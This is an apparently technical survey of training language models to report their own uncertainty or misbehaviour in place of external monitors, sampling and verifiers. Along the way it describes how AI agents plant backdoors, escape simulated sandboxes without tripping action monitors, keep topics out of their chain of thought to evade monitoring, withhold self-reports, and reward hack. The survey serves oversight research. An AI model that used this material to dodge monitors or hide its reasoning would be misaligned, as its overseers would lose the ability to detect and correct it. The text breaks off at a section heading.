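# Training AI models to emit their own warning signals in place of expensive outside checks

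## What is replaced, and by what

A self-emitted signal is a warning, confidence estimate or report that developers have trained a language model to produce about its own output. It can replace an external check, which is any test of that output that requires extra work on each use, such as having a second model review it or asking the model the same question twenty times to see whether the answers agree. Developers make this swap mostly to save money, because they pay for external checks every time the model runs but pay for most of a trained signal once, during training.

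A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task on its own, reading files and editing code through tool calls (structured requests that the surrounding software carries out). Suppose someone has slipped an instruction into its setup to plant a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, while it does the user's task. One defence is to have a second model read the record of every run and score it for misbehaviour. Another is to train the agent to call a reporting tool whenever it plants a backdoor. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, compared the two defences across 15 test environments, some of them like this example. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the training cut the rate of attacks that succeeded unnoticed from 56% to 6%, lower than the rate with GPT-4.1 as the outside reviewer. They add that the comparison favoured the reviewer,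 because few developers pay for an equally capable model to watch every run in wide deployment. The reporting call adds no overhead at inference, when people use the trained model.

### The four external checks

In repeated sampling, software asks a model the same question many times and counts how often the answers agree. The answers can differ because language models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The method needs only the answers, so it is easy to apply to a model that somebody else runs. However, twenty samples cost about twenty times as much as one, and for an agent they mean repeating a whole job that may have had effects in the real world. The method also misses mistakes that the model makes every time, because consistent answers look like certainty.

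A verifier is a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct. Examples include software test suites and proof checkers. Verifiers usually evaluate the answer against the task without using any information about how the model reached it. Comparing a number with a known result takes almost no compute, while having a model reason through a long solution can take more compute than producing the solution did. Many tasks have no verifier, and a test suite covers only the failures its developers anticipated.

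A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes on the way to each token. Running the model produces these numbers anyway, so a simple probe adds very little arithmetic and replacing it saves little. But a probe requires access to the model's internals, which most customers lack. An activation oracle is a larger tool of the same kind, a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) criticizes such decoders for lacking the full context and for tending to confabulate, that is, to produce plausible descriptions with no basis.

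The last check is the monitor, a model or classifier that reads another model's work and scores it for misbehaviour. The developer chooses what the monitor reads. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists as options the prompt, the agent's actions, its final output, its activations, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning some models write out before they act. In the paper's tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that read only the actions. Monitoring costs more as the record gets longer and the monitor gets larger. A monitor meant to stop harmful actions also adds a delay, because it has to finish reading before an action goes ahead.

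Developers already ration these checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal traffic that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts (full records of runs) for cases of its Claude models breaking into outside systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan picked out, about 2% of the total. The transcripts that the first scan passed over got no further review, which is the usual drawback of filtering records before a more thorough check.

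### The five forms a signal can take

The simplest warning signal a model can emit is a stated confidence, such as saying it is 80% sure of its answer. Anyone can read this signal, and producing it takes a few extra tokens, or many more if the model reasons about its confidence first.

Software can also take a score from the probability of a single token. Before a model emits a token, it computes a probability for every token it might emit. If the text so far ends with a question such as "Is the answer above correct?", the probability of "yes" serves as a score between 0 and 1. This takes very little compute and gives finer gradations than the round numbers that models tend to state. However, the user never sees the score, and the developer needs access to the token probabilities.

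A flag, such as the reporting call in the coding example, is a token or tool call that the model emits during a task to signal that something is wrong. Because the flag arrives during the run, software can halt the agent immediately. The weakness is that the model has to produce the flag unprompted, at the right moment, in the middle of other work.

In an after-the-fact report, the model describes its own conduct when asked, once the work is done. OpenAI researchers have trained a version that they call confessions. Asking directly may draw out more, but the model has to generate an additional answer, and any harm has already happened.

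An observer is a separate speaking role that developers add to the same model as the assistant and train to answer questions about what the assistant did or will do. It can take arbitrary questions, whereas a flag has one fixed meaning. Each question requires the model to generate another answer, so of these forms, the observer comes closest to a monitor in the compute it uses.

### Paying once

Developers can train any of these in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model examples of inputs paired with desired outputs and adjust its weights (the numbers that training sets) to make those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning can learn the errors in its examples. Reinforcement learning can produce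 behaviour that no example contained, including reward hacking, where the model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task.

Either way the developer needs labels, which are correct verdicts attached to cases. To get them, the developer runs the expensive checks on a limited set of cases, then trains the model to produce the results directly. Training a model to reproduce the result of a more expensive procedure or model is called distillation. Amortization refers to the savings from running the expensive checks once, to make training labels, so that later uses need only the learned signal. For part of the training data in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and had another model write questions and answers about what the responses had in common. The trained observer then answers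 such questions without drawing the five samples.

The change pays after a number of uses that a short formula gives:

$$N^{*} = \frac{\text{labelling cost} + \text{training cost}}{\text{cost of the check per use} - \text{cost of the signal per use}}$$

Suppose, with invented prices, that a monitor costs 4 cents per run and a flag costs almost nothing. The developer spends 800 dollars to have the monitor label 20,000 runs and another 1,200 dollars on training. Replacing the monitor with the flag recovers that 2,000 dollars after 50,000 runs and saves 4 cents on each run after that. The fixed cost can be modest. Lee and colleagues trained their flag on about 400 pairs of runs per model, and at that scale any widely used agent would easily reach the break-even point.

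Two things can make this calculation wrong, and one is replacing the model. Labels for a confidence signal record what one particular model gets right and wrong, so a new model needs new labels, and the count of uses restarts from zero. If the developer replaces the model every few months, the 50,000 runs have to happen within those months.

The formula also treats the signal as being as good as the check. Suppose that one run in a thousand is bad, that the signal misses a tenth of the bad runs the check would have caught, and that each miss does 100 dollars of damage. The added loss averages 1 cent per run, which cuts the saving from 4 cents to 3 and moves the break-even point to about 67,000 runs. At 400 dollars of damage per miss, the saving falls to zero, and no number of runs is enough to break even. The price of the check will probably decide the matter for a chatbot that answers trivia,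 but the cost of a miss far outweighs everything else in the formula for an agent with access to a company's servers.

### Measuring a signal

Whether a signal is as good as a check is therefore a question about counts. Here are 1,000 imaginary runs of an agent that has learned to raise a flag:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good runs | 19 | 931 | 950 |

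Recall is the share of bad cases that a signal catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good cases that it wrongly marks as bad, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. The work of following up the flags depends not only on these two rates but also on how common bad runs are. In the table, 40 of the 59 flags are genuine. If only one run in a thousand were bad, 10,000 runs would yield 8 genuine flags and about 200 false ones at the same rates. A false positive rate of 5% can therefore be too high to use, even though it sounds low. Lee and colleagues allowed their monitors that rate in the main comparison and note that it is higher than is typically acceptable in deployment.

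Many signals are scores, and the developer has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a warning. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. To compare signals without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a signal scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good cases score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one good case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

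AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score in the example by ten leaves AUROC at 0.83, even though the worst run's stated risk drops to 9%. Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a calibrated model reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Calibration alone does not show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 70% confidence on every one has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score, a common training target, reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

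### Inside information and shared mistakes

Besides being cheaper, self-emitted signals may catch problems that outside checks miss, because a model's computation may contain information about its work that doesn't appear in its output, such as whether it changed an answer to please the user. The observer experiment offers some evidence of this. Across its oversight tests, the observer reached a mean AUROC of 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data, but without the assistant's weights, reached 0.684 and 0.647. That gap probably overstates the advantage of access. An outside monitor that only read the transcripts, with none of this training, scored 0.828, so the two larger models seem to have done poorly for reasons beyond their lack of access. The difference between 0.828 and 0.907 is a more cautious estimate, and still a useful improvement.

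However, the warning now comes from the system being tested. A model that has misunderstood a question bases its confidence on the same misunderstanding. Lee and colleagues found an example when they searched for prompts that would defeat their flag. Agents reported themselves less often when the prompt presented the hidden task as routine compliance work, which made the misconduct look legitimate and so gave them less reason to report it.

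How much this matters depends on whether the checks miss the same runs. Two checks that each miss 20% of bad runs will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, and the full 20% if they miss the same ones. The evidence favours keeping both kinds of check, since the monitors in Lee and colleagues' tests missed 38–46% of the attacks that the flag caught. However, an external monitor with the same training as the agent may well miss the same problems. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models.

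A faithful signal keeps tracking what it is meant to report, both on new cases and after further training. Training the agent does not change an external monitor, although the agent's behaviour may drift beyond what the monitor can recognise. A self-emitted signal depends on the same weights as the rest of the agent's behaviour, so any later training can alter it unintentionally.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

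The external checks are themselves becoming less effective. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests frontier models, the most capable of their time, before their release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is behaving as its developers intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which AISI published on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

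凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. When a model writes out no working, a monitor that reads the chain of thought has nothing to read. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

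AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes refusals, which made up 64% of that model's test episodes. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

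The institute sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and OpenAI's own research supports this view. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. They expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

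All this strengthens the case for a signal that draws directly on the model's computation, since such a signal does not depend on how much reasoning the model writes out. It also makes the signal harder to trust, because a model that can keep a topic out of its reasoning on instruction could presumably learn to withhold a flag if its training rewarded that.

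## Distilling repeated sampling into a stated confidence

Repeated sampling is the easiest external check to turn into training data, because the model generates most of the material itself. The developer has the model answer a few thousand questions several times each, and software converts each set of answers into a target confidence. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples that pair a question with an answer and its target, such as "Canberra, 70%". After training, the model answers a new question once and states its confidence in the same pass.

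The target can measure agreement, which is the share of answers that match each other, or correctness, which is the share that match an answer key. Papers on this subject sometimes call both self-consistency, but a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets a target of 100% from agreement and 0% from correctness.

### Measuring agreement

Strictly, self-consistency is the probability that a fresh answer to a question agrees with the answer the model has already given. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, write it as

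$$s^{*}(x,a) = P(A' \equiv a \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $a$ is the answer given, $A'$ is a new independent answer, and $\equiv$ means that the two count as the same answer. If seven of ten samples say Canberra, the estimate for Canberra is about 0.7. Software can compare numbers directly, but free text usually needs another model to decide whether two phrasings mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy measures how widely all the answers spread across different meanings. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, describe the usual procedure. Software goes through the sampled answers in order and puts each one into the first cluster whose first member means the same, or starts a new cluster if there is none. The share of answers in cluster $m$ serves as its probability $\hat{P}_m$, and the semantic entropy is

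$$SE = -\sum_{m} \hat{P}_m \ln \hat{P}_m$$

Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of 7, 2 and 1. Then

$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The maximum entropy for ten answers is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, reached when all ten differ in meaning. Dividing the example's entropy by that maximum gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

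None of these scores is yet a probability that the answer is right. For the same ten answers, self-consistency gives the leading answer 0.7, one minus the scaled entropy gives 0.65, and $e^{-SE}$, the conversion Yu and colleagues use, gives 0.45. Several of the methods below therefore add a calibration step, which uses questions with known answers to estimate how often the model is right at each level of agreement.

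Calibration cannot fix the worst case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Ten identical wrong answers form one cluster with probability 1, and because $\ln 1 = 0$, their semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten identical correct answers. A model trained on these labels learns to be confident in both cases.

### The Gemma study

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the whole procedure to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, and reports both the failure and the repair. Before training, the model answered 57.2% of 1,000 held-out trivia questions from TriviaQA correctly but stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. Its stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.554. Two internal signals from the same pass were better. The entropy of the model's first-token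 probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.701, and a linear probe on its last layer reached 0.805.

To make the labels, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other trivia questions and counted the correct ones. The target confidence was 5% for no correct answers and 15% for one, rising to 95% for ten. Cacioli calls these self-consistency labels, but they measure correctness.

Before collecting any evaluation data, Cacioli had publicly registered the plan, including the conditions for abandoning the project. The plan was to keep only the questions on which the most frequent of the ten answers was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This left 1,107 of the 2,000 questions. Training on these made the signal worse, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509. Accuracy also fell by 7.6 points, and the registered conditions required the project to stop.

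The filter dropped questions whose majority answer was wrong, which removed nearly every example of low confidence because Gemma's ten answers to a question were usually all right or all wrong. All ten were correct on 963 questions, none were correct on 729, and only 308 questions fell in between. A model can fit the remaining labels by writing 95% every time. Removing wrong answers from a training set is normally good practice, so other developers could easily make the same mistake.

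Cacioli then dropped the filter, trained again on all 2,000 questions with the same settings, and got an AUROC of 0.774. The registered plan did not include this run, so Cacioli calls it exploratory. It covers one model and one random seed.

A control with shuffled labels makes the result more believable. Cacioli trained another copy on the same questions and answers but shuffled the confidence targets at random. This copy fitted its training data about as well as the copy trained on the real targets, so it had memorised arbitrary numbers. On new questions its AUROC was 0.501, which is about chance. The improvement therefore came from the information in the labels, not just from practice at writing percentages.

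The paper compares the trained model's AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for the ten samples themselves and reports a loss of 22.5%. That comparison is misleading in two ways. Measured from chance, at 0.5, the trained model kept only about 55% of the signal. More importantly, the 0.999 comes from counting correct answers, which requires an answer key that a deployed system doesn't have for live questions. Such a system can measure only how much the samples agree. Across 36 combinations of models and datasets, Zollo and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.836 for agreement among 100 samples. Their models and questions differ from Cacioli's, but 0.836 is a more realistic estimate of how well sampling would have performed.

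The trained model also produced only two confidence values in practice, 5% on 494 test questions and 95% on 498. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it marked 95% and 22.3% of those it marked 5%. The two values are useful for separating more reliable answers from less reliable ones, but each is off by more than 17 points. A developer could not use them to pick out the least certain tenth of answers for human review, because about half of all answers share the bottom value. The labels probably explain this, since 84.6% of them were at the two extremes, and Cacioli suggests that larger models may give a smoother spread. However, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidences on coding tasks also clustered on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even after calibration training.

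Accuracy on the trivia questions fell by 7.5 points, from 57.2% to 49.7%. The fine-tuning itself, rather than the wrong answers in the training set, probably disturbed the model's answers, because accuracy also fell by 7.6 points in the filtered run, which contained no wrong answers. Cacioli proposes training the model to repeat its original answer word for word before adding a confidence.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark not used in training, accuracy rose instead, from 54.2% to 77.4%, and AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to have taught the model that much. The trained model had also changed its answer format, so Cacioli had to use different software to read its answers. The shuffled control gave readable answers to only 66 of 498 questions, so it is a poor comparison here.

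The labels took little compute to produce. Ten answers to each of 2,000 questions make 20,000 samples, and the trained model saves nine samples on every later question. By the break-even rule, the savings make up for the labelling after about 2,200 questions, not counting the compute for fine-tuning. A 7.5-point drop in accuracy would matter far more to most developers than the compute for those samples.

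### Better labels and cheaper ones

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, used much more computation for labelling. They sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and merged the answers that meant the same. They then used the answer key to fit a curve that maps agreement to accuracy. If answers with 70% agreement turn out to be right half the time, their label becomes 50%. They sorted the labels into five bands, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tuned the model to add the matching phrase to its answer. The curve raised AUROC from 0.680 to 0.784 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about social situations.

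In all four comparisons, the trained models had a higher AUROC than a check that clusters 20 samples by meaning, by margins of 0.026 to 0.183. The two methods had different information, which may explain how a distilled signal could beat the kind of check it replaces. The answer key shaped the training labels, while the 20-sample check measured only agreement among samples. Presumably the trained models learned something about which kinds of questions they tend to get wrong.

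These experiments also show a trade-off between the quality of the confidence signal and the accuracy of the answers. With a smaller model, adding three wrong answers per question to the training set raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but cut accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%. Hager and colleagues therefore used at most one wrong answer per question in their main experiments. They also found that the questions used for labelling should be new to the model. For a model already trained on them, the distilled confidence did slightly worse than plain token probabilities (0.873 against 0.892). This is awkward because developers often cannot tell what was in a large model's original training data.

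Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which label works best in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They sampled 20 reasoned answers per trivia question from Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and built training sets that differed only in the confidence written into them. One set used agreement among the answers, another used the share of correct answers, and a third used the score of a probe on the model's activations. The main measure was expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

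On three factual benchmarks not used in training, the original model's ECE was 0.542. Agreement labels reduced it to 0.236, correctness labels to 0.227 and probe labels to 0.113. Averaging the probe's scores over all the answers to a question reduced it further, to 0.099. Accuracy did not fall in any of these runs.

The share of correct answers estimated the model's accuracy on each training question better than the probe did, yet training on it produced a worse signal. Xi and colleagues think this is probably because a model can learn only what its activations reflect. Whether it gets a particular trivia question right 60% or 90% of the time may depend on details that its activations do not capture, in which case it can only memorise the label. A probe computes its score from the activations, so its labels contain mostly information the model can learn. Consistent with this explanation,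 the trained models fitted the probe's labels more closely. The method requires access to activations and an answer key for training the probe, and it has been tested only on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

None of these labels solved the problem of repeated wrong answers. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the model sometimes chose the same wrong option no matter how the researchers ordered the choices. Every source of confidence stayed high on those questions, between 0.65 and 0.89.

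Labels can also be much cheaper. Zollo and colleagues needed only two answers per question. Whether the second answer matches the first is a single yes or no, which is a terrible estimate of self-consistency for that question. But it is right on average, so pooling many questions with similar scores recovers the average self-consistency at each score. A pollster does the same thing when estimating turnout among 40-year-olds by asking many of them once each. In symbols, if $B$ is the yes-or-no match, $S$ the true self-consistency and $U$ any score computed from the first answer, then

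$$E[B \mid U] = E[S \mid U]$$

With 800 sampled answers in total, this method was better calibrated than regressions that used 8,000 answers to estimate self-consistency question by question. It ranked answers less well, with a mean AUROC of 0.685, or 0.708 when the data used to train the score had five answers per question. The score comes from a small regression on the model's activations, so the model never states it. A version that used another model's representation of the text did about as well, so the method can also be used with models available only through an API.

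In Semantic Self-Distillation, the cheap signal is a prediction of what the model might answer. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, train a small network, or head, that reads the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. An embedding model first turns each of 32 sampled answers into a list of numbers $z$, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. From the activations $h$, the head predicts a distribution $q(z \mid h)$ over that space as a mixture of bell curves, and training raises the density it gives to the sampled answers. The uncertainty score is

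$$H_2 = -\log \int q(z \mid h)^2 \, dz$$

which is larger when the predicted meanings are more spread out. Software can compute it exactly for this kind of mixture, with no sampling.

On TriviaQA, the head's mean AUROC across seven models was 0.708, slightly above the 0.699 for the spread of the 32 samples. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 0.700 and 0.676. Phillips and colleagues attribute part of the gain to repeated answers. When all the samples agree, the measured spread is zero even if they are wrong, but the head learns from many questions and still gives such cases different scores. Semantic entropy did better than both, at 0.804. The predicted distribution also works as a test of whether an answer belongs to the question at all, with AUROCs between 0.895 and 0.989 on TriviaQA, but it is little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

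Like the regression, the head is a probe. So is the predictor in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which takes its labels from the confidence a model expresses after answering. Those later estimates had the best calibration but took about 2.3 to 2.5 times the resources to obtain. The predictor predicts them from the question alone, which helps when software has to decide whether to generate an answer.

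The price of labelling varies enormously between these designs. The table leaves out fine-tuning and differences in quality, and counts only sampled answers:

| Design | Samples used for labels | Check replaced | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zollo and colleagues, two answers each | 800 | 100 samples | about 8 |
| Cacioli | 20,000 | 10 samples | about 2,200 |
| Phillips and colleagues | 128,000 | 32 samples | 4,000 |
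| Hager and colleagues | 2,000,000 | 20 samples | about 105,000 |

A specialised tool that answers a few hundred questions a day might not reach 105,000 before the developer replaces the model.

### Why the Brier score rewards a truthful probability

With reinforcement learning, a developer can train a model's stated confidence without first computing a target for each question. The model answers and states a confidence $q$, and a verifier then marks the answer correct ($a = 1$) or wrong ($a = 0$). The developer subtracts the answer's Brier score, $(q - a)^2$, from the reward.

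Suppose the answer has probability $p$ of being correct. The average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the model minimizes its average loss by stating $q = p$. If the true probability is 70%, the average loss is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.27 for 95%, and 0.30 for 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Some reasonable-looking alternatives are not proper. If the penalty were the plain distance $|q - a|$, its average at $p = 0.7$ would be $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is lowest when the model always states 100%.

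The Gemma results show the miscalibration that training on the Brier score would correct. By Cacioli's figures, the model's stated confidence, which is always either 95% or 5%, has a Brier score of about 0.206. Replacing every 95% with 77% and every 5% with 22% would lower the score to 0.175 without changing the AUROC.

A model might still earn a perfect Brier score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by adding a point for correctness, so that the reward is $a - (q-a)^2$, where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If $q$ equals the true probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

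The logarithmic score, another proper rule, fails here. If the model truthfully states its confidence $p$, its average reward is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This is 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and about −0.19 for one with an even chance of being right, so the model would earn more by giving the wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed to create uncertainty. Adding the Brier term to the correctness reward cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, with accuracy at 62.1% rather than 63.0%. On six other benchmarks, ECE was 0.21 with the term and 0.46 without it. The model's stated confidence was less impressive at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.69 on the training task and 0.68 on the other benchmarks.

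Sampled labels can still help inside reinforcement learning. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers per question and measured their spread with a measure related to semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of separate clusters. They used known answers to convert that spread into a probability of error, then rewarded the model for stating an uncertainty close to it. The model's answers were fixed before this step, so the reward could not change them. The reward uses the plain distance between the stated uncertainty and the target, which is harmless here because the target is already a probability rather than a single right-or-wrong outcome.

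They compared this with a Brier reward. On trivia and similar questions, the sampled targets gave a lower ECE (7.2% against 15.7%) but also a slightly lower AUROC (81.5% against 83.4%). On school mathematics problems, which neither version had trained on, ECE was 3.2% with the sampled targets and 33.3% with the Brier reward. This may be because each fixed answer is either right or wrong, so a model that memorises the outcomes gets the best Brier reward by stating 0% or 100%. A sampled target gives the model a graded number to learn. The comparison covers only one 7-billion-parameter model.

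### Changing the answers instead

Yu and colleagues leave the confidence alone and train the answers, so that agreement becomes a better sign of correctness. For each question the model produces eight answers during training. A correct answer earns more if it agrees with the others, and a wrong answer earns more if it disagrees with them. If $Q$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of the other answers that agree with it, the extra reward is

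$$Q\hat{p} + (1-Q)(1-\hat{p})$$

This addresses the case of ten identical wrong answers by training the model to make its wrong answers differ from one another. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.705 to 0.913 on the training task, and from 0.747 to 0.834 on average over four datasets. The reward for correctness is still needed. When the researchers trained on the agreement term alone, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 examples, because a model can vary its wrong answers without ever producing a right one.

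This method improves the external check but doesn't remove it, because the developer still has to sample several answers to every live question. But it can reduce the number of samples needed. The trained model had a higher AUROC with 8 samples than the original had with 32.

### Uncertainty that only exploration reveals

All the single-pass methods depend on a model being able to estimate from one attempt how much its other attempts would have varied. Podolak and Verma (2025) doubt this in *Read Your Own Mind*. They contrast the view that a model reads its confidence off an internal state that already represents its uncertainty with the view that no such state is available and the model has to explore alternative answers before it can state a reliable confidence.

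One study tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on 270 questions. When the model answered immediately, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. Semantic entropy over ten samples had an AUROC of 0.88 but used about 14 times as many tokens. When the model first reasoned for roughly as many tokens as the ten samples used, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose to 0.72 overall and to 0.84 on factual questions, where semantic entropy scored 0.89. The improvement on factual questions came even though the extra reasoning did not make the answers more accurate.

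A second model then estimated the uncertainty from the reasoning alone. Given about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, it reached an AUROC of 0.841, nearly the same as the 0.851 of the first model's stated confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that the first model's confidence summarises the alternatives it has written down and does not draw on a separate hidden estimate of uncertainty.

That conclusion goes too far, because they prompted the model but did not train it. They showed that asking does not bring the information out, but the model may still have it. Before training, Gemma's stated confidence was just as poor, yet a probe found a good signal in the same pass. Fine-tuning then brought much of that signal into the stated number without any written reasoning.

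The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim. A model trained on agreement can at best learn $E[S \mid H]$, the average self-consistency $S$ of all cases with the same activations $H$. If two questions produce the same activations, but one would yield ten matching answers and the other only five, the trained signal must give both the same value. On TriviaQA, Phillips and colleagues found that a probe trained to predict semantic entropy from the question scored 0.759, while sampling the answers scored 0.804, so sampling provided a little information that this probe did not. On MMLU, a probe trained on correctness even outscored semantic entropy, 0.679 to 0.663.

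The loss is probably larger on problems that take many steps, because the answers can diverge at steps the model has not yet reached. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, stated confidence on mathematics needed about 3,500 tokens of reasoning to come close to semantic entropy, which used only about 240. A developer who adds that much reasoning just to get a confidence would do better to sample. But reasoning also improves the answers. With about 220 tokens of it, the model solved 56% of the mathematics problems, while the most common of ten immediate answers was correct on 25%. When a model writes out a long solution anyway, it has already done the exploration, and stating a confidence at the end adds only a few tokens.

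## Distilling a verifier or monitor into a cheap score

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, a verifier marks every practice solution right or wrong. Those marks can also serve as labels for a confidence signal, so no extra labeling is needed. Questions from users after deployment have no answer key, and the model is a poor substitute for the verifier. *FABSVer* (2026) describes a tendency among models trained this way to judge their own wrong solutions correct.

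Developers can train the model to write a second answer that assesses the first, but this roughly doubles the compute needed for each solution. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses less compute by training the model to encode the verifier's score in the probability it gives to one unused token at the end of its solution.

### How LaSeR works

A language model's vocabulary includes tokens that never occur in ordinary text. For two of their three models, Yang and colleagues picked a marker that normally introduces an image, which a model solving text problems has no reason to print. Once the solution is complete, software runs the model for one more token and looks up the marker's probability. The score is

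$$r_s = \beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y) - c]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the solution, $z$ the marker, and $\pi_\theta(z \mid x,y)$ the probability that the model gives the marker right after the solution. The constant $c$ is the average log probability of the marker before training, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The score is 0 if training has left the marker's probability where it was, and it rises as that probability rises.

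The verifier's mark $r_v$ is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. Training adds a squared-error loss to the usual objective, so that the model maximises

$$J_{\text{usual}} - \alpha\,E\left[(r_s - r_v)^2\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the score matters compared with solving the problems. If most solutions in a batch are right, a model could keep this loss low by scoring everything near 1. The method therefore reweights the loss so that right and wrong solutions count equally.

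As an illustration with invented numbers, let $c = -20$ and $\beta = 0.1$. After a wrong solution the score should be 0, so the marker's log probability should stay at −20, which is a probability of about two in a billion. After a right solution the score should be 1, which needs a log probability of −10, so the model would print the marker after only about one in 22,000 right solutions. A reader would almost never see the signal, so software has to read it from the probabilities.

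The paper's own settings make the marker even rarer. It uses $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, with $c = -23$ for the two 7-billion-parameter models and $c = -25$ for a 3-billion-parameter one. At $c = -23$, a score of 1 corresponds to a probability of about two in a million.

Yang and colleagues chose this tiny target deliberately. When they instead pushed the token's probability towards 1 after every right solution, the model earned markedly lower rewards on the mathematics itself, presumably because such a large change to its output probabilities disturbs everything else it has learned. Raising the probability from one in ten billion to two in a million disturbs very little.

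### Why the normalising term drops out

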